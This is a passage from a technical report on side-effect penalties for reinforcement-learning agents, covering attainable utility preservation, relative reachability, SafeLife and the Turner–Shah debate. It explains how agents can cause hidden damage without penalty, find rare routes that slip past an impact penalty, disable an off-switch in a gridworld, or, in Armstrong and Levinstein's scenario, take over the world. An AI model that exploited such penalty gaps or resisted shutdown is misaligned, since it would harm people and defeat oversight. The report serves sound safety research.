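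Replacing one pattern with another is a harder case. The *SafeLife* documentation describes agents that clear away a green pattern and then build their own grey one in its place. If the grey block has the same shape and brightness as the green one, the image and the auxiliary reward are the same before and after the replacement, but the side-effect score would rise by 4 for a two-by-two block. The agent might still be penalized for the steps in between, while the square is empty.

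The loss of colour might also have contributed to the weak result in prune-still-easy, although Turner and colleagues do not suggest this. The agent in that task must remove red cells and leave green ones alone. If the two look alike in the intensity image, the penalty discourages removing red and green cells about equally, and only the task reward gives the agent a reason to treat them differently.

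It is not entirely clear whether the network for Q_E lost colour information along with the auxiliary reward. The paper presents the shrunken intensity images as part of learning the auxiliary Q-function, but elsewhere explains that the auxiliary reward functions trained on such images "while all other learning used the internal SafeLife state representation". If the Q_E network received the internal state, it could use a cell's colour to predict how the screen would develop, even though the reward it was predicting contained only brightness. If it received the images, it could infer colour only from brightness. In either case, the policy network received more information about the green cells than the goal meant to protect them included.

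It would be fairly easy to test directly in SafeLife how protection against side effects depends on what the agent observes. The software lets researchers restrict the agent's field of view and the channels it receives, while the side-effect score still uses the full board. Removing the colour channels from every network would show how much of the protection depends on colour, and shrinking the field of view would show what happens to green patterns that the agent disturbs from a distance.

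## What the penalty registers when a damaged variable is missing from the state

Part of the result of such a test follows from the definitions of the two measures. Let s be the true state of the world and φ(s) the agent's representation of it. Let h be a variable that φ(s) omits, such as the condition of the pipe behind the wall. The argument is the same whether the encoder lost h or no sensor ever detected it. The derivations and worked numbers in this section are this report's own unless the text cites a source.

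### Damage that leaves no trace

Take two true states that differ only in the pipe: s, where it is whole, and s°, where it is cracked. Since φ omits the pipe, φ(s) = φ(s°). Suppose also that the pipe never influences anything that φ records. Each possible next representation z is then equally likely from both states,

P(z | s, a) = P(z | s°, a) for every action a

and the same holds at every later step.

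Now pick any goal whose reward g depends only on φ. Let Vₙ(s) be the most the robot can expect to earn for this goal in n steps. Start from V₀ = 0 and compute

Vₙ₊₁(s) = g(φ(s)) + γ · max over a of Σ P(z | s, a) Vₙ(z)

where the sum runs over the possible next representations. If Vₙ depends only on the representation, then so does Vₙ₊₁, because s and s° give the same reward and the same chance of reaching each z. The two states therefore have equal values for every n. As n grows, these values approach the optimal value V, so V(s) = V(s°) for every goal defined on φ.

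Suppose the robot bumps the wall, which cracks the pipe and changes nothing else. For each auxiliary goal,

Q(s, bump) = g(φ(s)) + γV(s°) = g(φ(s)) + γV(s) = Q(s, ∅)

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* calls the list of an action's Q-values its attainable-utility profile. Bumping the wall and doing nothing have the same profile, however many random goals the agent has, so every term in the AUP penalty is zero.

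Relative reachability gives the same result. Each target x is a possible value of φ, and its reachability is the value of a goal that rewards reaching x. Every x is equally reachable from both states, so no term in the sum is positive.

Most harmful actions also change something the robot does record. If the robot cracks the pipe by landing hard after a jump, the jump also changes the robot's position, and the penalty for that change may be above zero. But a soft landing on the same square gets the same penalty, so the robot has no reason to land softly.

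A learned penalty on the current features is zero for this damage whenever the two feature lists match. AUP and relative reachability depend on what the agent can do in the future, so they are guaranteed to be zero only if h also has no later effect on φ. They can therefore respond to some hidden damage that a learned penalty would miss.

### Representations that predict themselves

The condition in this proof closely matches bisimulation, an idea from the theory of Markov decision processes. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, credit the version with rewards to Givan, Dean and Greig. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. Researchers use this to shrink large problems, since bisimilar states can share one table entry without any loss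 to the task. For goals defined on φ, the whole pipe and the cracked pipe are bisimilar, and giving them a shared entry hides the crack.

An agent that acts only on what it observes can miss even more. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with trace equivalence, which treats two states as the same if every sequence of actions produces the same probabilities of observations from both. Suppose one pipe has an even chance of cracking now, and another has an even chance of cracking just before the robot would notice. Inspecting the pipes in the meantime would show whether the first had cracked, but not whether the second would. The robot can't inspect them, so both give it the same observations and the same value for every goal.

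Exact bisimulation is a strict standard, because a tiny difference in probability breaks it. Ferns and colleagues therefore define a distance between states. One common form is

d(s, s′) = max over a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ · W ]

where W is the least cost of rearranging the probabilities of the next states from s into those from s′, when moving probability between two states costs their distance d. It is the same kind of earth-mover distance that SafeLife uses to score damage. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates a result of Ferns and colleagues that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than d.

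This bound applies to hidden damage that leaves a faint trace. Suppose a cracked pipe's only visible effect is a 1 percent chance of a damp patch that the camera picks up at the next step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, any two states are at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 apart. The distance between the intact and cracked pipes is then at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.09, so the crack changes any goal's value by at most 0.09, even if the leak ruins the building.

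A designer who judges a representation by how well the robot does its task may see no problem. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarizes five ways of merging states from their earlier work. The strictest keeps everything needed to predict rewards and transitions, as bisimulation does. The others keep the Q-values of every policy, the optimal Q-values, the best action and its value, or the best action alone. In all but the last case, the best plan for the merged states is also optimal in the full world.

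Their example is a small grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. A representation needs the colour and both coordinates to preserve the optimal Q-values, but only the coordinates to preserve the best action and its value. Neither representation includes the counter, although one of the agent's actions does nothing except raise it. If the counter stood for the water level in a basement, an agent with either representation could plan its task perfectly and would incur no penalty for flooding the basement.

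Engineers have good reasons to want a self-contained representation, one that predicts its own future. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call a representation an information state if it and the agent's action together predict the next reward and the next representation as accurately as the agent's entire history would. An agent with an information state loses nothing by ignoring the rest of its history. They also report that training agents to predict their next representation and reward significantly improved Q-learning in the larger environments of a maze benchmark.

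A designer can make a representation φ more self-contained in two ways, which have opposite effects on the penalty. If φ records a lamp that works only while the pipe is whole, the designer can add the pipe, so that φ can predict the lamp, or delete the lamp, so that φ no longer has to predict it. In the extreme case, a representation that always outputs the same number predicts itself perfectly, and every penalty computed from it is zero. Requiring φ to predict the task reward rules out this case but protects only features that affect the task.

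Adding variables until the representation predicts itself can still leave out the damaged one. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any grouping of states and finds the smallest set of splits that makes the grouping self-contained. If the first grouping separates lit lamps from dark ones, the algorithm also has to separate whole pipes from cracked ones. It never makes that split if nothing in the first grouping depends on the pipe. The better a representation predicts itself in this strict sense, the less an omitted variable can influence what φ records, so the penalty responds less to damage to that variable. The algorithm also needs a model of the true states, including the pipes, and a designer who had that model could add the pipe directly.

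### A lamp ten steps away

Now suppose the damage shows up later. A lamp at the end of a corridor runs on water pressure and lights only while the pipe is intact. The robot's representation records which square the robot is on and, once the robot is beside the lamp, whether the lamp is lit. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends beside the lit lamp.

The robot can bump the wall or do nothing, and its recorded state at the next step is the same either way. Counting that step, it needs ten steps to reach the lamp. If it leaves the pipe whole, it can then earn 1 at every step from the tenth on, which with γ = 0.9 is worth

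0.9¹⁰ × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9¹⁰ × 10 ≈ 3.49

If it cracks the pipe, the lamp is dark and it earns nothing. The true loss for this goal is therefore about 3.5.

Whether the AUP penalty contains that loss depends on how the agent learned its Q-function. In one-step bootstrapping, the agent adjusts each estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next recorded state. Here that gives

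Q(bump) = 0 + 0.9 × V(next recorded state)

Q(no-op) = 0 + 0.9 × V(next recorded state)

The next recorded state is the same in both lines, so the estimates are equal and the penalty is zero. The penalty would stay zero even if the robot cracked the pipe a million times in training and found the lamp dark each time. The dark lamps lower the estimate for the square next to the lamp, then for the square before it, and so on back along the corridor. But each square has only one estimate, which the robot uses whether the pipe is whole or cracked.

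The alternative is to train on full returns. The agent waits until the journey is over, adds up the discounted reward it received, and adjusts its estimate for the first action towards that total. Journeys that began with a bump end at a dark lamp and total 0, while those that began with a no-op total 3.49. The action is an input to the Q-function, so the two averages stay separate.

Suppose that in training the robot makes this choice once per journey, bumps the wall half the time, and then drives to the lamp and stays there. Someone repairs the pipe before each new journey. Once learning settles, the estimates are:

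| How the agent learns the auxiliary Q-function | Q for the no-op | Q for the bump | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation with the pipe in the state | 3.49 | 0 | 3.49 |
| One-step bootstrapping, no memory | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0 |
| Mixture of returns with weight 0.95, no memory | 2.84 | 0.64 | 2.20 |
| Full returns, no memory | 3.49 | 0 | 3.49 |
| One-step bootstrapping, remembers the last 8 actions | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0 |
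| One-step bootstrapping, remembers the last 9 actions | 3.49 | 0 | 3.49 |

The 1.74 is the average of 3.49 and 0, for the same reason that the robot in the rug example predicted a penalty of 5 for every push.

### What the averaged values represent

Sinha and Mahajan describe this averaging in general. When an agent runs Q-learning on an incomplete state, its estimates still converge under standard conditions, but to the solution of a different problem. In that problem, the recorded states are the complete states, and their rewards and transitions are averages over the true states behind them, weighted by how often each true state occurred during training.

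The weights depend on how the agent behaved in training. If the robot had bumped the wall on one journey in ten, both one-step estimates would be 3.14. If it had bumped the wall on nine in ten, both would be 0.35. The penalty would be zero either way, because the bump and the no-op lead to the same entry in the averaged problem. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the convergence result to agents with an additional term, such as one that rewards varied behaviour. The term changes how the agent calculates the value of the next recorded state, but that value is still the same for both actions.

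Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* that full returns behave differently because, unlike one-step bootstrapping, they don't assume that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future. They illustrate this with a T-shaped maze. The colour of the first square indicates whether the reward is up or down at the far end, but the corridor squares all look alike, and the junction looks the same in both cases. When the squares that look alike are averaged together, the prediction is that going up succeeds half the time. In the real maze, going up always succeeds after one colour and never after the other.

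Many algorithms mix the two methods. For each n, they add the rewards from the first n steps to the estimate for the state that follows, and weight this sum by (1 − m)mⁿ⁻¹. With m = 0 this is one-step bootstrapping, and as m approaches 1 it becomes full returns. Allen and colleagues follow convention and write λ instead of m, but elsewhere in this report λ is the strength of the penalty.

In the lamp example, the robot doesn't find out whether the lamp is lit until the tenth step, so only sums that reach that step reflect the crack. These sums have a total weight of m⁹, so the penalty is 3.49 × m⁹. This is 2.20 for m = 0.95, but only 0.007 for m = 0.5.

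In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues learned the auxiliary Q-function with a modified form of PPO and list a mixing weight of 0.95. If they applied this weight to the Q-function in the usual way, AUP could in principle register some hidden damage without any memory, but the response would fade quickly with delay. For an effect that first becomes visible 100 steps later, 0.95⁹⁹ of the response would remain, or about 0.6 percent, and ordinary discounting would reduce it further.

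Full returns also have weaknesses. They measure the reward the agent received under the policy it followed, not what it could have received under the best one, and Allen and colleagues likewise analyze the values of a fixed policy. If the robot went on to the lamp in only one journey out of five, the difference between the two averages would shrink from 3.49 to 0.70. If a fifth of the no-ops came after a bump had cracked the pipe, the estimate for the no-op would fall to 2.79, and the penalty would fall with it. If the robot never bumped the wall in training, it would have no returns to learn the difference from.

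Learning from full returns would not help relative reachability. AUP compares two actions, and the Q-function can store a separate average for each. Relative reachability compares the states that follow those actions, and here their representations are identical, so any function of the representation gives them the same reachabilities, however the agent learned it.

The robot also receives no penalty later, when it finds the lamp dark. The stepwise baseline compares its action at that moment with doing nothing for one step, and the lamp would be dark either way.

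### Adding memory

Both measures can register the crack if the agent remembers the bump. Sinha and Mahajan use the term agent state for any summary that the agent updates from its latest observation and action. A simple agent state holds a fixed number of recent observations and actions.

With one-step bootstrapping, the memory has to last until the damage becomes visible. A robot that remembers nine actions still has the bump in its record when it is one square from the lamp, so it can learn that this record leads to a dark lamp and pass the difference back one step at a time to the original choice. A robot that remembers eight actions has just lost the bump at that point. It has a single estimate for the histories with and without the bump, and this average spreads back through every earlier step. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the robot remembered the bump for most of the journey.

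A recurrent neural network has no such fixed cutoff, because it updates its summary at every step and can learn what to keep. Allen and colleagues improve this learning by training two estimates of the same value with different mixing weights and penalizing the network for any difference between them, which they call the λ-discrepancy. The two estimates agree when the recorded state is complete. If they differ under any policy, they differ under almost every policy.

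The researchers tested this on four games that require memory, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent can sense only its surroundings. Agents trained with the additional term did significantly better than ordinary recurrent agents in all four. In the largest version of a game about collecting rock samples, the ordinary agents learned to leave immediately for a small reward and never learned to do better.

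A designer could also use the λ-discrepancy to detect that a side-effect penalty rests on an incomplete state. In the lamp example, the one-step estimate for the bump is 1.74 and the full-return estimate is 0. But the state can be incomplete without any discrepancy. Allen and colleagues give the example of a game in which gains and losses cancel, so both methods estimate every value as zero, although adding a little random memory usually revealed the problem. Damage with no later effect on φ never causes a discrepancy, so this check fails in the case where the penalty is zero for every goal.

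The robot also can't learn everything that matters later from memory. If pipes sometimes crack by themselves, the robot can't tell from its history whether a pipe is cracked until it reaches the lamp. This is acceptable for a side-effect penalty because the robot did not cause those cracks. If the robot's own bump caused the damage, it can infer this from the record of its actions, provided the record is long enough and training showed what such bumps lead to.

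### Damage that comes with visible changes

Even if the pipe affects nothing the robot will ever observe, the action that cracks it may also disturb things that φ records. For example, a hard landing that cracks the pipe might also knock boxes off a shelf. Both measures penalize the loss of the boxes, so the robot avoids hard landings near shelves even though it has no information about pipes.

This protection depends on which actions the robot can choose from. Suppose it can drive around a low step or jump down in one of two places:

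| Plan | Reward for time saved | Penalty for recorded changes | Total | Pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive around | 0 | 0 | 0 | Whole |
| Jump beside the full shelf | 1 | 2 | −1 | Cracked |
| Jump beside the empty shelf | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Cracked |

If nearly all the shelves are full, jumps at random places that crack a pipe almost always knock down boxes too. The robot, however, chooses the plan with the highest total, which is the jump beside the empty shelf, the rare case where a pipe cracks and no boxes fall. It chooses this jump without representing the pipe or aiming to get around the penalty. A designer who looked at data from random jumps could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that penalizing fallen boxes protects pipes too.

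Making the penalty more than eight times as strong would stop the jump, since 0.8 − 8 × 0.1 = 0. It would also stop the robot from doing anything useful that disturbs its surroundings slightly more than the jump does.

The correlation is more reliable if the harm and the visible change share a cause that the robot can't avoid. If every jolt strong enough to crack the pipe also shifts the crate the robot is carrying, and φ records the crate's position, then the robot can't avoid the penalty by jumping somewhere else. It would have to secure the crate, and the protection fails once it finds a way to do so that loses less reward than the jump gains.

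### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose making such gaps hard to find by recording an enormous number of variables. Their concern is a very powerful AI that could pursue a harmless-sounding goal in a catastrophic way. Its total score is u − μR, where u is the task score, R measures impact and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They cap u but not R, so that the AI can't offset a huge impact with a huge task score.

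The baseline is a world in which the AI never switched on. To make this a real possibility, the designers send the activation signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. The AI then compares its predictions for the world given that the signal arrives with its predictions given that it doesn't.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe the world by a long list of coarse, varied measurements, since comparing every atom would be useless when any action moves some of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think restraining a superintelligent AI would take millions of such variables, if not billions.

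Nobody has to measure these variables, because the AI works from its own predictions. They also don't need exact definitions. The stock exchange figure could be whatever signal comes down a particular wire, even in a world without a stock exchange. The list should leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use.

The variables on this list are chosen in the hope that any plan with a large effect on the world would disturb at least one of them. Unlike a learned penalty, the list is not meant to contain the things people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein expect loopholes to become harder to find fairly quickly as the list gets longer, because the AI has to satisfy every constraint at once.

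Their first formula for R is poorly suited to damage on the scale of a pipe. Write v for one complete combination of values for all the variables. The formula is

R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | not X)|

Suppose there are 100 independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low without the AI. Every combination then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI forces one variable to be low, half of the combinations become impossible and the others become twice as likely, so no probability changes by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. R is practically zero, even though the AI completely controls one of the listed variables. R becomes large only if the AI makes the whole future much more predictable, which suits Armstrong and Levinstein's concern with an AI that takes over the world. Half the sum of the differences, the total variation distance, would be 0.5 in this example. Armstrong and Levinstein allow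 for other versions of the formula.

### How search defeats a long list

To estimate how long the list has to be, suppose each harmful plan has a 1 percent chance of disturbing any given variable, independently of the others. With N variables, the share of harmful plans that disturb none of them is 0.99ᴺ. For 1,000 variables this is about 0.00004, so an agent that found a harmful plan by accident would almost certainly incur a penalty.

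An agent that can compare a million harmful plans would still find about 43 that disturb nothing on the list. With 2,000 variables, the expected number drops to about 0.002. The list therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of plans, so squaring the number of plans doubles the length needed. This supports the expectation that long lists are hard to evade.

However, the model assumes that the variables are independent, which real variables often aren't. A thousand temperature readings from the same room add little more information than a single reading. A cracked pipe in a warehouse also has no noticeable effect on measurements taken on Io, in Dhaka or at the South Pole. If none of the listed variables responds to a certain kind of damage, adding more variables like them doesn't help. A long and varied list therefore works better for damage that spreads than for damage that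 stays local.

A more capable agent can also act on the listed variables. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set every variable to whatever value it wanted, so the list is meant to catch the AI before it gets that far. A much weaker agent could do the same on a small scale by knocking boxes off a shelf and then putting them back. AUP with a stepwise baseline is harder to get around in this way than a comparison of final outcomes, because the robot is penalized when the boxes fall and putting them back doesn't cancel the penalty. To avoid the penalty, the robot has to find a way to crack the pipe without ever disturbing the boxes.

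Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a measure without a fixed list. It estimates how much randomly chosen data about the future an ideal observer would need to conclude that the AI had been switched on. A crack that eventually caused a flood would leave many clues. But the AI must estimate what the ideal observer would find, so it still needs a model in which bumping a wall can crack a pipe.

They raise a related worry about any penalty that the AI calculates for itself. If the result depends on how the AI processes its inputs, changing that processing could change what the penalty measures. An AUP agent's encoder does this kind of processing. If later training made the encoder stop representing the fallen boxes, the agent would lose even the penalty that had protected the pipe by correlation.

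### Missing experiments

A brief search found no experiment from 2020 to 2026 that hides a damaged variable from relative reachability or AUP and then scores the damage, though one may exist. Turner and colleagues wrote in 2020 that AUP "has not yet been evaluated in partially observable domains".

Later work comes close to testing this case. Turner and colleagues used a partially observable model in 2022, but the hidden variable was the goal the agent would eventually receive. Side effects increased when the box-pushing experiment removed the floor surface from the robot's state, but that experiment used a learned penalty. The grey images in SafeLife may have hidden the colour of the cells from the auxiliary goal, but nobody ran the same agent with colour for comparison.

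Researchers could test this directly in a small gridworld where a vase stands on the shortest path through a room. They would remove the vase from everything the agent observes but still count breakages. If breaking the vase has no other effect, then by the argument above, an agent with either penalty should break as many vases as an agent whose penalty is the same whether it breaks the vase or goes around it. If a broken vase also keeps a visible door shut further along, AUP trained on full returns should protect the vase to some extent, but AUP trained with one-step bootstrapping should do so only with a memory that lasts until the agent reaches the door.

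A third version could test protection by correlation. Breaking the vase would usually scatter visible coins, except on one hard-to-find route. Early in training, agents should leave most vases alone because scattering the coins is penalized. With further training, breakages should rise again as more agents find that route, while the penalty they incur stays low.

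## How the description of states shapes a measure that uses no human values

A designer who records every variable that could be damaged still has to decide how finely to record each one. Relative reachability averages over states, and the designer decides what counts as one state. Describing the same room differently can therefore change the penalty a great deal, even though the calculation uses no human values.

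### One vase, two ways of counting

A room's state might record only a vase. In one description, the intact vase can be in any of 99 positions, and every broken vase counts as the same state, "broken". A robot that can carry the vase around can reach all 100 states. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only one, so the penalty without discounting is 99/100 = 0.99.

Another designer doesn't care where the vase stands but wants the robot to sweep up any shards. This designer records one intact state and 99 arrangements of shards, and the robot can push the shards from any arrangement into any other. The robot again starts with 100 states within reach, but it now loses access only to the intact one when it breaks the vase, so the penalty is 1/100 = 0.01.

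In general, with m intact states and n broken ones, the penalty is m/(m + n), so a designer who recorded 99 of each would get 0.5. The penalty also depends on what the robot can do with the shards. If it can choose how the vase breaks but can't move the pieces afterwards, only one arrangement remains reachable, and the penalty under the second description rises to 0.99 as well.

Suppose that going around the vase reduces the robot's task reward by 0.05, and that β, the weight of the penalty, is 1. Under the first description, the robot goes around. Under the second, it walks through the vase, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose by going around. A larger β would fix this if only vases were at risk. But suppose the robot must either break the vase or crack a pipe, which the state records only as intact or cracked. The penalty for cracking the pipe is 0.5, so the robot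 cracks the pipe under the first description and breaks the vase under the second. Since β multiplies both penalties, no value of β changes which is larger.

The measure still partly works as a fallback here, because under both descriptions it penalizes breaking a vase that nobody taught the robot to protect. But it can't sensibly set the size of that penalty or rank different kinds of damage.

### Random goals depend on the count too

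Attainable utility preservation has the same problem when each state gets its own random reward. With 100 states within reach, the robot can usually find one with a reward close to the maximum. Under the first description, breaking the vase leaves it with only the reward for "broken", which is mediocre on average. Under the second, it loses one state out of 100 and can nearly always find another with almost as high a reward. Ignoring travel time, the average loss per step is about 0.49 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second, so the gap between the two descriptions is even larger than it was for relative reachability.

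When goals are defined on latent features, the encoder determines how much each object counts. Suppose three of its outputs track the position of a crate and one tracks a lamp. Random weights between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so the crate gets an average total weight of 1.5 and the lamp 0.5, though nobody chose to give crates three times the weight. What the outputs track depends on the training images. A shadow that darkens 400 pixels can add forty times as much to the reconstruction error as an equally dark crack that covers ten, so an encoder with few outputs will tend to represent the shadow rather than the crack. Differences in size are less of a problem in SafeLife than they would be in a warehouse, because the game draws every cell at the same size.

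Finer descriptions aren't always better either. In an online discussion with Turner, Krakovna warned that random goals in the real world would mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules. This could weaken the penalty. If the state records only whether a vase is intact, breaking it lowers the best reward for a random goal by 1/6 per step on average, or about 0.167. If the state also records which of 10,000 arrangements the air is in, and the air shuffles at random at every step, the robot can't choose among the arrangements. Each goal's rewards for an intact vase and for a broken one then become separate averages of 10,000 random numbers. Both averages are close to 0.5, so the loss shrinks to about 0.0016. The designer could compensate with a λ a hundred times as large, but would have to know how much irrelevant detail the state contained.

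Krakovna noted that an agent with limited perception would avoid some of this, since it couldn't distinguish the arrangements of air. However, limiting the agent to what people can perceive might also hide a poisonous gas from it. Lindner and colleagues see two more problems with coarse features. Small disturbances in a chaotic environment can grow until they affect even coarse features, such as the weather. An advanced system may also predict better by changing its own features, but then the designer no longer controls how fine they are.

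Krakovna also worked out a description that would remove much of the arbitrariness. It would assign two configurations of the world to different states whenever their true rewards differ, and merge as many of the others as possible. If nobody cares about the colour of a vase, blue and green vases share a state. Auxiliary goals defined on these states keep the same values when someone later adds colour to the description. Relative reachability also stays the same, as long as it measures whether the agent can reach "a blue or green vase" and doesn't count the two separately.

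Building this description requires knowing which differences people care about, and the fallback was supposed to work without that knowledge. It doesn't require a full account of human values, because the designer has to know that intact and broken vases differ in value, but not which is better or by how much. Since the description leaves out the size of these differences, it doesn't produce sensible weights, and a trivial difference in value splits a state just as a serious one does.

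### Impact on agents instead of states

Turner thought that attainable utility avoided the problem. In 2018 he listed properties that an impact measure should have, including being value-agnostic and representation-agnostic. A value-agnostic measure does not depend on complicated information about human goals. A representation-agnostic measure gives roughly the same result for the same actions however the agent describes the world. He wanted the measure to be value-agnostic because people need one mainly in case value learning fails, and a measure built on value learning could fail at the same time. The same reasoning supports using a value-agnostic measure as a fallback for learned side-effect penalties.

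In *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner claimed that attainable utility preservation has both properties. He objected that relative reachability needs a sensible representation of the world and a perfect measure of distance between states. The two counts of the vase support his objection.

His 2018 version defined goals on the agent's history of actions and observations instead of on states. *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (Barnett, 2019) describes the theoretical set of goals as all computable utility functions, weighted by their complexity. This weakens the dependence on description but doesn't remove it, because complexity depends on the programming language. A goal's weight usually halves with every extra bit of program length, so if one language needs ten more bits than another to express "keep the vase intact", that goal gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less weight. The length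 of a translation program between the two languages limits how large such differences can get, whereas nothing limits how many arrangements of shards a designer can record. But no agent can compute values for all these goals, so in practice somebody has to choose a few.

Turner later argued more broadly that impact happens to agents, and that researchers had been wrong to think of it as a change in the state of the world. On this view, an event has a large impact on someone if it greatly changes their ability to get what they want. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world's state enormously but matter to no one, while ruining the planet would matter a great deal.

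This example shows a difference between the two measures. Suppose the state records two arrangements of the stars and 1,000 conditions of the planet, and the agent has a single chance to jumble the stars. If it does nothing, it can reach 1,000 states. If it jumbles the stars, it can reach 1,000 other states but none of the original ones. If it ruins the planet instead, it can reach only 10 of the original 1,000.

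| Action | Relative reachability | Average change in best reward for a random goal |
|---|---|---|
| Jumble the stars | 1,000/2,000 = 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Ruin the planet | 990/2,000 = 0.495 | 0.09 |

Relative reachability ranks jumbling the stars as slightly worse than ruining the planet. With random goals, attainable utility ranks ruining the planet as about 90 times worse than jumbling the stars, because 1,000 new states offer nearly the same best reward as 1,000 old ones. Attainable utility therefore stops penalizing the exchange of one set of options for an equally good one. But it doesn't determine how many states to record, and the average loss for the vase still ranges from 0.49 to 0.0001 depending on that number.

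After talking with Turner, Rohin Shah, who had led the work on inferring preferences from the state of a room, distinguished the theory from the method. The theory explains how large an event seems to someone in terms of that person's actual goals. The method has to substitute other goals because the designers don't know the actual ones. The theory may well be independent of how people describe the world, as Turner argues, since a bonus of $20,000 feels the same whatever someone believes matter is made of. But it is independent because it uses the person's values. A method that leaves those values out has to get its goals from another source, such as a list of states, a camera image or an encoder.

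Turner gave an example with goals defined on a camera image, such as seeing as many blue pixels as possible. If someone permanently paints part of a wall yellow, the agent can look at another part of the room, so its attainable values hardly change. He counted this in the method's favour, because a patch of paint shouldn't have a large impact. By the same reasoning, the penalty is just as small if the agent breaks a blue vase in a room with other blue objects, because it can look at those instead.

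A commenter on the 2018 proposal described a similar gap. An agent with the goal of winning an online game of Go against a friend could irreversibly replace the friend with a simple program while the screen still showed the friend's name. The agent could then no longer beat the friend, but a goal defined on future screens would be as attainable as before. Turner answered that the goal had never required checking who the opponent was. That is true, but it means a goal about observations protects only what can be verified from those observations.

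Turner wrote that the description of states can't treat everything as a single state, but that it is good enough if it can represent what people care about. A fallback has to work without a list of those things, so its designer can't check whether the description meets this standard.

By 2019 Turner had also dropped the enormous set of goals. In the comments below Barnett's post, he said that introducing the method that way had been a mistake, and described its purpose as having the agent achieve its goal without gaining or losing power. An agent that makes paperclips, for example, could lose reward for becoming more or less able to make paperclips. This version needs no separate description of the world, because the only goal it uses is the task the agent already has. But when Turner and colleagues used the SafeLife task reward as the auxiliary goal, the agent damaged about as many green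 cells as one with no penalty. The method may still limit an agent's power, but that is a different purpose from protecting vases and pipes.

### Objective, safe and useful

Shah doubted that any measure could meet every requirement on Turner's list. As Barnett quotes him, he thought it hard for a measure to be objective (independent of human values) and safe (preventing every catastrophic plan) while still letting the agent do useful things. He said he had not proved this.

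He pointed out that a trivial penalty satisfied nearly all of Turner's requirements. If the most an agent can gain from its task is 1, and every action except the no-op carries a penalty of 1.01, the agent never acts, so the penalty is certainly safe. It also contains no human values.

Shah's other example suggests why a better formula might not be enough. Suppose people cared about being the best at board games more than almost anything else, so that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, was a catastrophe. A measure without information about values must give AlphaGo the same score in that world as in ours, so it would either forbid AlphaGo in our world, where it is harmless, or permit it in the other.

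Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to switch it off and play without it. He argued that real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, and that human goals don't take the form "never lose a single game". Another participant, Wei Dai, suggested that some human goals might take that form, such as never causing an instance of extreme suffering. Turner also warned against concluding that a problem has no solution because nobody has found one yet.

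Shah seems right to me about a complete safeguard, at least if it has to work whatever people value. But the conflict arises only if the measure must prevent every catastrophe. A fallback can be objective and useful while preventing only some harms. The gridworld agent that stopped wedging crates into corners is a modest example. Such a fallback will also sometimes block welcome changes, as when the robot let the toy train run out of power.

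### Approval through the off-switch

Turner's other answer was that his measure picks up some information about human values without any value learning. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an agent that has been switched off can achieve nothing, so its attainable utility for every goal is zero. Any action that changes the chance of a shutdown therefore changes all its attainable utilities. Suppose the agent could achieve 0.8 for some auxiliary goal if it stays on, and that doing nothing carries a 1 percent chance of a shutdown. If an action would annoy people enough to raise that chance to 6 percent, the expected value falls from 0.792 to 0.752, and the agent incurs a penalty of 0.04 for that goal.

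If people commit to switching the agent off only when it behaves badly, the agent has a reason to avoid whatever they would disapprove of, without anyone having to list those things in advance. Turner expected this to produce "a limited degree of value awareness".

Shah accepted that this would help but thought it depended heavily on the circumstances. In his example, an agent might predict that people would like it to stop an approaching asteroid, but the penalty would still discourage it from acting. He also argued that the measure becomes less value-agnostic the more it relies on approval, and that he would regard a version with strong approval effects as a form of value learning. Turner maintained that the measure needed no value-learning input. Both descriptions seem fair, since the information comes from people but reaches the agent through its predictions about the off-switch.

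As a fallback, this mechanism could protect a pipe in plain view that no supervisor had ever mentioned, provided the agent could predict that someone would notice a crack and object. It would do little for a pipe behind a wall. Turner wrote that an agent would cause small harms only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out, and hidden damage is most likely to meet that condition.

The experiments provide no evidence about approval. In SafeLife, nobody can switch the agent off. In the gridworld with an off-switch, the shutdown came after two steps unless the agent disabled the switch, so the timing of the shutdown contained no information about what people approved of.

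Turner gradually abandoned his list. In his 2019 reply to Barnett, he no longer wanted it to guide the research, though he thought Shah's three requirements were "about right". He proposed looking directly at whether an agent might make what people want harder to achieve, or gain so much power that people could no longer correct it. On 31 July 2020 he added a note to the list saying that he no longer endorsed grading impact measures this way, but he did not say that measures without human values were useless.

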